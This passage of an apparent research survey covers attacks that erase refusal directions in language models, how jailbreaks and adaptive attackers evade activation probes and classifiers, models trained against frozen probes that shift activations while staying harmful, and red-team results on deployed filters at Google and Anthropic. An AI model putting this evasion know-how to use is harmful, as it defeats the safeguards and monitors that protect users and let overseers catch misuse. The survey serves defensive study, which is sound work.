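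The latent-trained model did worst when each model was attacked with its own direction, though its gap from the original is within the margin of error. It did best when all three were attacked with the same direction. An attacker would use the most effective direction, which for all three models was the one from the latent-trained model. That direction left 16.9% of refusals in the latent-trained model, 13.7% in the embedding-trained one and 10.8% in the original, so latent adversarial training helped slightly against this attack.

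It also produced a better tool for attacking other models. When used to attack the original model, the new direction left only about half as many refusals as that model's own direction. A developer who publishes a hardened version of a model may therefore make the earlier version easier to attack.

Abbas and colleagues found that ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three models, so the feature had not moved between layers. The old direction worked less well on the latent-trained model, which shows that the direction had changed, but an attacker who recomputed it at the same layer would have found the new one.

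### Training on more varied refusals

Refusals in training data tend to start the same way, often with "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this habit helps explain why a single direction can control refusal. Suppose the model is learning to begin a refusal with token r. The training signal at the last layer pushes the activation along

$$w_r - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

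where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k as the next token, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with the same token, w_r is the same for every harmful request, so training pushes all of them in much the same direction. More varied openings should push them in different directions.

Labunets measures this with stable rank, which is one divided by the largest of the shares q defined above. For the opening tokens, the stable rank is exactly one divided by the frequency of the most common one. If 70% of refusals begin with "I", it is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and if ten openings are equally common, it is 10. Much of this variety is lost inside the unmodified model, whose activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 on several sets of harmful requests.

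Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different opening tokens for the refusals. He compared the models once each refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals. The unmodified model showed a similar pattern on groups of harmful requests that it refused with more varied openings.

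The three Llama-2 models fit this pattern too. The shares that Abbas and colleagues report imply a stable rank of about 2.3 for the embedding-trained model, 2.0 for the original and 1.9 for the latent-trained one. The models' refusal rates after ablation of their own directions follow the same order. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the agreement is encouraging because the experiments were so different.

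This defense would be easy to apply, since a developer only has to rewrite the refusals in the training data. But the attacker in these tests could remove only one direction. When a feature is spread over several directions, an attacker could try removing several, as in Muhamed and colleagues' repeated ablation. Labunets did not test such attacks and says varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense.

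### How many directions refusal has

The value of spreading refusal depends on how many directions it already has, and researchers disagree about that even for unhardened models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that there are many. They search for directions directly instead of averaging activations. Adding such a direction must make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found cones of these directions, which are sets of perpendicular directions that also work when mixed with non-negative weights. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

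A cone alone doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms. In the earlier example, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the model refuses whenever the component along r̂ is above 4, it refuses a harmful request with a signal of (3, 4), whose component is 5. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), with a component of 3.2, and removing the second leaves (3, 0), with a component of 1.8. Either edit stops the refusal, and the two removed directions are at right angles, yet the model uses only one direction to decide whether to refuse.

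Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one of two perpendicular directions can weaken the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that pass a stricter test, in which removing one must leave the other's presence in the activations almost unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test against both the difference of means and one another, and removing them still produced harmful answers far more often than removing random directions did. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference of means.

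If a defense was trained only against the difference of means, an attacker can search for a direction that the training never touched, and may also be able to suppress it with a prompt. The researchers built nonsense suffixes that suppressed one of these independent directions and produced a jailbreak 36% of the time. The directions may be less distinct than they look, because the researchers optimized all of them toward the same target answers.

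*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* agrees that there are several directions but finds that they do nearly the same thing. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, along nearly the same curve. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusal. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core shared by all 11 kinds, plus many features specific to one or a few.

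Removing the directions gave a less clear result. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% of the refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. Removing the direction for safety refusals turned only 1.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that doing so made safety refusals collapse.

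The newest study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the disagreement. It measured how many directions are needed to switch refusal on and off reliably in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and more added little. Directions found by different methods often worked equally well. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five directions failed. Llama kept refusing, and the edits began to make Qwen's replies incoherent.

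One direction can be enough to control safety refusals, even though several different directions could each do so. For a defender, the number of directions matters less than whether refusal continues when some of them are removed. An attacker can stop refusal by removing any one direction if refusal needs all of them, but has to remove every direction if any one is enough. Wollschläger and colleagues' results show some of both, since removing each independent direction alone made the model answer some requests it had refused, and removing several made it answer more.

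Models that reason in writing before they answer may have a backup defense in that written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), changing a reasoning model's activations was less effective when its written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed activations. An attacker who controls the weights can have the model write new reasoning, so the backup protects the model only if the attacker keeps the original reasoning.

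### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model could also stop refusing a request while still recognizing it as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this by comparing activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with the harmless ones.

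They then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, but the second is less convincing because "No" resembles a refusal. In the discussion of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agree that the refusal direction may simply make refusal words more likely.

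Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of whether an instruction is harmful. If this holds widely, an attack can remove refusal without removing the information a defense needs to restore it.

The directions for refusal and for recognizing harm are more distinct in some layers than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1 8B the two nearly coincide around layer 12 and are close to perpendicular by layer 27, with a similar structure in five model families. An attacker who removes a refusal direction computed in the middle of a network may therefore also remove some of the model's recognition of harm.

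Measurements at layer 27 also complicate Yu and colleagues' claim that different jailbreaks suppress the same feature. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Requests rewritten by another model suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active. They still succeeded, so an active refusal direction at that layer doesn't guarantee a refusal. In all three cases, signs of harm reappeared as the model wrote its answer.

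HARC fine-tunes the model so that both directions become active together on harmful requests and harmful answers. An attack that suppresses one would also have to suppress the other. After fine-tuning, the two directions were much better aligned in the trained layers and later ones, but their alignment barely changed in earlier layers. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 on the two models that Chua and colleagues used for their main experiments. They considered only attackers who write prompts. An attacker with the weights might find it easier to remove both directions in a single edit once they are aligned.

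Other evidence suggests the two signals are less independent than this account implies. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both with Zhao and colleagues' approach and found that they moved together. The refusal reading was 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations above the average for harmless requests when the model refused, and 2.5 to 3.1 when it answered. The harm reading followed the same pattern, so the requests that got past refusal often registered as less harmful too.

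### Evidence that a feature has moved

Cosines, ranks and shares of variance are correlational measures that describe where harmful and harmless activations differ, but not whether the difference affects whether the model refuses. A new difference in an early layer could be a side effect of training, and an old one in a late layer could remain after it stops affecting refusals.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction, but only at the edited layers. If the model still refuses, it may be using another direction, or the edit may not have fully removed this one, as seems to have happened on Gemma-4-31B. If refusals disappear, researchers still need to read the replies, because the edit may have left the model unable to answer properly. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions from the R2D2 model at step 50, refusals of safe prompts fell from 100% to zero, but every reply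 in the helpfulness test was empty or nonsensical.

To show that the feature moved, a study must find that the old direction no longer works on the hardened model, that a refitted one does, and that the refitted one lies somewhere else. Xie and colleagues' model at p = 0.3 meets the first two conditions, but success rates alone don't show where the new direction lies. Abbas and colleagues found a changed direction at the same layer. Lan and colleagues found a direction at a different layer, but removing it there didn't restore harmful answers.

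A study of one model can disprove a general claim. Abbas and colleagues' result shows that latent adversarial training doesn't always disperse refusal, and Lan and colleagues' comparison copy shows that a large rotation doesn't guarantee robustness. Neither result shows what usually happens. Lan and colleagues trained each version only once, so a second run with a different random seed might put the best direction at another layer. The studies that cover several model families mostly measured models as released, before anyone had hardened them against these attacks.

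## Probes as monitors and as training signals

A model that no longer refuses through its old direction may still represent harm clearly, and a company that hosts the model can monitor that representation. A probe only has to find some difference between harmful and harmless activations, whether or not the model uses that difference in deciding what to write. Developers use probes to monitor a model's traffic, and researchers have also trained models to stop triggering them. Attackers push the probe's score down in the first case and the training process does so in the second, and either can lower the score without removing the harm.

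### Training a probe and setting its threshold

A linear probe computes one number from an activation x:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

The developer collects activations from text labeled harmful or harmless and fits w and b to them, usually by logistic regression. This method converts z into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and chooses the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. The probe then flags anything that scores above a threshold.

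Choosing the threshold is a separate decision. In the two-dimensional example, harmful requests average 6.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 1.4, both with a variance of 1. Suppose both groups are normally distributed and a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 17,846 |
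| 4 | 8 | 4,656 |
| 4.5 | 29 | 967 |

At a threshold of 4, the probe classifies more than 99% of each group correctly, but more than four in five of its alarms are false because harmful requests are rare. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem when they built probes for Gemini models (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

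A threshold that works on one set of prompts can fail on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families and applied them to later models built from each. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well on the later models as on the base models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

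### Why a fixed probe is a fixed target

An attacker only has to get a harmful request's score below the threshold, not all the way down to a typical harmless score. In the example, an attack that lowers the average harmful score from 6.4 to 4 makes the probe miss half of all harmful requests. To bring the miss rate back to 0.8%, the defender would have to lower the threshold to 1.6, which would flag 42% of harmless requests.

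Keeping w secret gives a probe only limited protection. Anyone who measures the same model will find that harmful and harmless activations differ in roughly the same direction, so an attacker with a copy can train a substitute probe and practice against it without the provider seeing. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, using a probe set to flag 1% of harmless responses. Harmful responses evaded the probe 75% of the time when the attack was not designed to evade it, and 93% when the attacker had first practiced on a substitute. The rotation result suggests that a copy of an earlier version of the model might also be enough.

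More generally, inputs optimized with full access have got past activation monitors, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes.

### Training a model against a probe

Training against a probe raises the same problem, except that the model's own weights can now change to lower the probe's score. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, used probes to teach safe behavior to models that had none. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives fuller results for the same design. It used Llama 3 8B, after Heretic had removed its refusals, and an early Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse.

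At each of 50 steps, the model answers a few harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scores every token of the answers at layer 19. Training then changes the model to reduce

$$\underset{\text{tokens}}{\text{mean}}\ \max(0,\ 1+z)\ +\ \beta \times (\text{change in predictions on ordinary text})$$

A positive z means that the probe classifies the token as harmful, and a token no longer adds to the penalty once z falls to −1. The second term keeps the model's other behavior close to the original. The researchers either froze the probe, continued to train it after each step, or fitted a new one from scratch after each step.

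The table shows StrongREJECT scores for 40 harmful requests with a single linear probe. Lower scores are safer. The last two columns give the AUROC of a new probe fitted after training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe during training | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, plain request | Llama, prefilled | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
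| No training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The new probe scored 0.89 on the untrained Llama, which shows that removing refusal had left harmfulness detectable inside the model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

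Training against the frozen probe reduced the probe's part of the loss to zero, but the model went on giving harmful answers. It had shifted all its activations, harmful and harmless alike, toward the side that the probe counted as safe. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean subtracting (3, 4) from every activation. Harmful requests would then average 1.4 and harmless ones −3.6, and a probe with a threshold of 4 would catch only about one harmful request in 200. But the gap between the groups would still be 5, so moving the threshold to −1 would fully restore the probe. Linear erasure would require the two averages to be the same, so this shift does not achieve it.

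Updating the probe removes the benefit of such a shift. After each step, the researchers retrained the probe on the same labeled answers, run through the changed model. A uniform shift moves those answers too, so the retrained probe's boundary moves with them and the penalty returns. To keep its score low, the model must then produce text whose activations resemble those of harmless answers, and the simplest way to do that may be to write harmless text. This would also explain why a new probe still works. The penalty applies to harmful text that the model writes, and the model can avoid it without losing the ability to recognize harmful text written by others.

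The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the feature relocated, and the original probe would probably have become useless. A defender who refits the monitor can still follow the feature. Recomputing the refusal direction during training had failed for Xie and colleagues, but that direction had to control refusal, while a probe only has to tell the labeled answers apart.

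*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that a developer who can retrain the probe has little need for an ensemble of probes.

### What the probe-trained models do instead

The models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model defined a "bomb" as an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers look compliant but contain placeholders, and many are broken text, especially from Mistral. Some of the drop in harm therefore comes from lost coherence, as with circuit breakers.

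The models refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, but the test counts only refusals, so a model that answered a different question from the one asked would still pass.

Heretic had little effect on the models trained with updated probes. Their harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while ordinary Llama 3 went from 0.09 to 0.76. However, the attack kept whichever edit left the fewest refusals, and these models had hardly any refusals to remove, so an attacker who searched for harmful answers directly might do better. Three of the four models trained with probes refitted from scratch became more harmful, by 0.18 to 0.22.

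Further training undid the defense. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, a Llama model trained against 16 nonlinear probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the safety training was a small update that later training overrode. A customer who fine-tunes such a model for a harmless purpose could remove its defense by accident.

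The same method worked more cleanly on honesty. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Its answers stayed coherent, so training against probes doesn't always produce broken text. The researchers picked the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts used for the reported results, which probably inflates these scores slightly.

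Some researchers object to any training against probes because the model might learn to evade the tools used to audit it. The result with the frozen probe justifies this worry, but only for that probe. The results with the new probes are good evidence that harm stayed readable in these models, but 50 steps is a short training run. A longer or stronger run might teach a model to hide harm in ways that the updates don't correct.

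### Probes for Gemini

A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the model already produces. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. They said the probes still needed testing against adaptive attacks.

Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read only the user's input and were trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short.

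Early probe designs failed on very long prompts. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short attack in a long document barely changes the average. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, a typical length for the long test prompts, and each ordinary token scores −1. An attack of 20 tokens that score 10 each raises the average only from −1 to −0.9998.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average catches the attack, but it also flags harmless prompts in which a single token scores high by chance. If one ordinary token in a million scores 10, 59% of harmless prompts of this length contain at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a single stray 10 among nine scores of −1 gives 0.1, whereas the attack still gives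 10.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Type of input | Average over tokens | Highest tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Over several turns | 63.3 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
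| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by another model | 47.6 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Very long, ordinary | 0.5 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security talk over several turns | 8.2 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The selected probe fixed the problem with long prompts without being trained on any. Training a more conventional design on long prompts also worked, cutting its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much. An automated search through about 2,500 designs independently arrived at probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

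The fifth row comes closest to an adaptive attack, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of those inputs, slightly fewer than the simple average. The highest-token probe missed only 3.9%, but mainly because it flags so many inputs of every kind. The 42.5% figure may understate the danger, because the model that rewrote the attacks made one attempt at each, without learning how the probe had scored it. In an earlier version of the test, the attacker got feedback over ten turns, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. That result is stronger evidence of a weak attacker than of a robust probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

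Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best results. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone while consulting Flash on fewer than one query in ten, although the error bars are wide. But an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Flash, so an attacker only has to get a low enough score from the probe.

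Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect cyber misuse, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment.

### A monitor with a secret key

Substitute probes work because anyone with a copy of the model can find the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations. Aremu and colleagues instead derive the direction from a secret key. The provider uses the key to draw a random vector for each monitored layer, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point toward the vector when it writes something harmful and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures the cosine between the activations and the vector, averages it over the response with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. An attacker may know all of this except the key. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions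 are almost perpendicular, so a vector drawn from a guessed key reveals almost nothing about the real one.

Attackers who practiced on a monitor with a different key evaded the real one in 37% of harmful responses, compared with 93% for the ordinary probe and at least 79% for two text classifiers. Each monitor flagged 1% of harmless responses. Practicing on several keys didn't seem to help. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, only 16 evaded all four practice monitors, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth. That rate is also about 37%, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

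The keyed method also fine-tunes the model, so comparing it with the ordinary probe doesn't isolate the effect of the secret key. Comparing monitors with different keys tests that effect more directly. By construction, the prompts always evaded the monitor they were developed against, and they evaded monitors with other keys 24% to 59% of the time.

The 37% rate still makes the defense look stronger than it is. The same attack without any practice on a monitor evaded the keyed monitor 68% of the time, and an attacker who knew this would skip the practice. The two rates come from different sets of prompts, so they may not be strictly comparable, but the fairer reading is that the key lowered the best evasion rate from 93% to about 68%. Removing the advantage of adapting is a real gain, but the monitor still misses many attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On the other three kinds of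 attack in the study, it missed 34% to 67% of harmful responses.

The method depends on the attacker learning nothing from the real monitor, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query it. A company that suspends accounts after an alarm reveals something about each decision, so the key would protect best when the company responds slowly or in secret. That conflicts with the quick bans that limit an attacker's attempts. The method also offers little to developers who release weights. Someone with the watermarked model could presumably recover the secret direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless responses, much as researchers find the refusal direction.

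The fine-tuning cost the model up to 2.2 points on seven standard tests, with the largest loss in coding.

### Reading the answer as the model writes it

A probe that reads only the prompt has to judge the request before the model starts answering. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed reading the activations at the first few tokens of the answer and stopping the model if they look harmful. The main target was prefilling, where a compliant opening can make the activations at the end of the prompt resemble those of an ordinary helpful reply. Mitra argued that once the model continues from that opening, its activations should show where the answer is going.

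The paper appeared in June 2026 with detection rates for several models, including rates on inputs chosen to evade the probe. In November, Mitra added a notice that the empirical results were unsupported because of errors in the evaluation code. The notice covers the claims that earlier defenses miss prefilling and that the new probe catches it, so the method currently has no usable detection rates for either adaptive or non-adaptive attacks.

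Mitra maintains that the theoretical argument survives. According to that argument, any defense that checks one layer for resemblance to harmless activations will miss an attack whose activations resemble them. This is true almost by definition. Only experiments can settle the useful question of whether an attacker can get a harmful answer while keeping the activations inside the harmless region. The argument also applies to Mitra's own probe, which checks a single layer as well, though a later one.

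Chua and colleagues provide better support for monitoring the answer, because they saw signs of harm reappear there after a jailbreak. But a monitor trained only on single exchanges could still miss the multi-turn answers that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, no matter how late in the answer it reads.

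## Deployed safeguards under sustained human attack

A company that hosts its model can keep its monitors hidden and retrain them after each attack it discovers. The fullest public record of how well this works comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack several generations of its filters. Most of these filters read only text, and the latest was the first to use the model's activations. The record is therefore better evidence of how well defenders do when they can respond to attacks than of how well hardening an internal feature works.

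### The first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of filters. One reads the user's prompt before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the model once that estimate passes a threshold. Both filters are language models, and neither uses the activations of the model it guards. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. Another model uses the list to write training examples for the filters, so Anthropic can cover a new kind of misuse by editing the rules and retraining.

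The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple model in which an attacker gets a full answer to each step with probability 60%, the best result in their tests. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all the answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher because the steps are unlikely to be independent, since a method that works on one question will often work on similar ones.

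For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained more than five.

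In many of the best reports, red-teamers had exploited the grading rather than the filters. The grader awarded points for expected details, so a long, rambling answer could earn enough points without being very useful. Other red-teamers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the response.

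The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. But the human red-teamers never attacked this version, so the 2025 paper's test of the practical system was much weaker than its test of the prototype.

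### What its failures changed

The practical design, which filters inputs and outputs separately, did worse once people attacked it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk flaws in this design. A flaw counts as high-risk if one attack method gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer. Four of the methods got answers to all eight, and finding one of these took 27 hours on average.

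The attacks worked because each filter read only half of the exchange. Attackers could scatter or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. These disguises also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

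Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the next version screened everything with a small filter and sent only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. The final version uses a probe on the model's activations for the first screening. The table gives the results of the paid red-teaming programs, with running costs relative to the first system.

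| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Methods that answered all eight questions | Running cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

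The number of flaws per attempt fell by about half from the first system to the second and by almost three quarters from the first to the last, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally weak, chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable to the newer one about one time in four. For the first and last systems, the figure is about one in seven. The guarded models and some of the questions and payments also changed between tests. The drop in running costs is much more certain than the gain in robustness.

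The zero in the third row covers only the paid program. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside it found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the last row could have the same limitation. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, but don't report the results for each version.

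The paper also compares its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The improvement is far smaller when measured against the paper's own figure for the older design, 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### Adding a probe

The probe had to judge an answer token by token, but its training labels covered whole exchanges. An answer can open innocently and turn harmful later. Training the probe to call every token of that answer harmful would teach it to object to innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the error at each position t a weight that grows with the averaged score z:

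$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, training acts mostly on the third position, so the opening can keep its low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weights put most of the penalty on the worst false alarm, which is useful because a single alarm cuts off the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

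On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone did nearly as well as a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their suspicion scores were also less closely correlated than those of two text filters, so an attacker who fools one is less likely to fool the other by accident. But this was a static test on prompts that red-teamers had written without trying to evade the probe, and Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights using the same data they tested it on.

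In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the text filter, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. As with the Gemini probes, an attack that keeps the first score low enough never reaches the second stage. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours. They made about 114 attempts per hour, so they had probably automated much of the work. This result is the best evidence so far that a monitor using activations can withstand attackers who adapt to it, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed, and it doesn't cover attackers who have the model's weights.

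The bounty program doesn't reproduce real conditions either. The first program counted people as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, so a block evidently didn't end their access. A real service could suspend such an account. Participants in that program also knew the system's design and could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. These conditions made the test harder for the defense. But red-teamers earned their money once an answer reached half the detail, and Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

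### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effort more directly by timing how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In a talk, AISI's Xander Davies gave the underlying figures as 10 minutes and 7 hours, for models six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) also reported that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable.

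Attackers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering rather than smarter models. If that is right, developers shouldn't expect the next generation of models to be safer without continued work on safeguards.

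Increasing the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is a large improvement, but seven hours is still only about one working day for an expert. Only the first person to find the jailbreak has to spend that time. Anyone who receives the method afterward can use it with almost no effort until the company notices and blocks it. A 40-fold increase in search time therefore protects a service much better if the company also discovers new attacks quickly.

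A more recent model may have done better than AISI's 2025 results would suggest. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had strong filters against cyberattacks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that AISI, the US government and others had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic made the statement three days after the release, in response to a narrower bypass that someone had already found.

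### Retraining on a few examples

Rapid response means retraining a filter soon after a new attack appears instead of trying to anticipate every attack. The defender collects a few examples of the attack, has a language model write many more like them, a step called proliferation, and then fine-tunes the filter on the enlarged set. *Rapid Response* (2024) found on a benchmark that fine-tuning substantially reduced the success of both the sampled attacks and attacks outside the sample. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. According to the paper, proliferation helped the filter generalize from so few examples.

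Patches carried over to variants, at least in that test. This is the favorable case in Majumdar and Chavan's model, where one repair covers a family of attacks. But the benchmark used attacks chosen in advance, and KataGo's repairs had also worked well until the attacker retrained.

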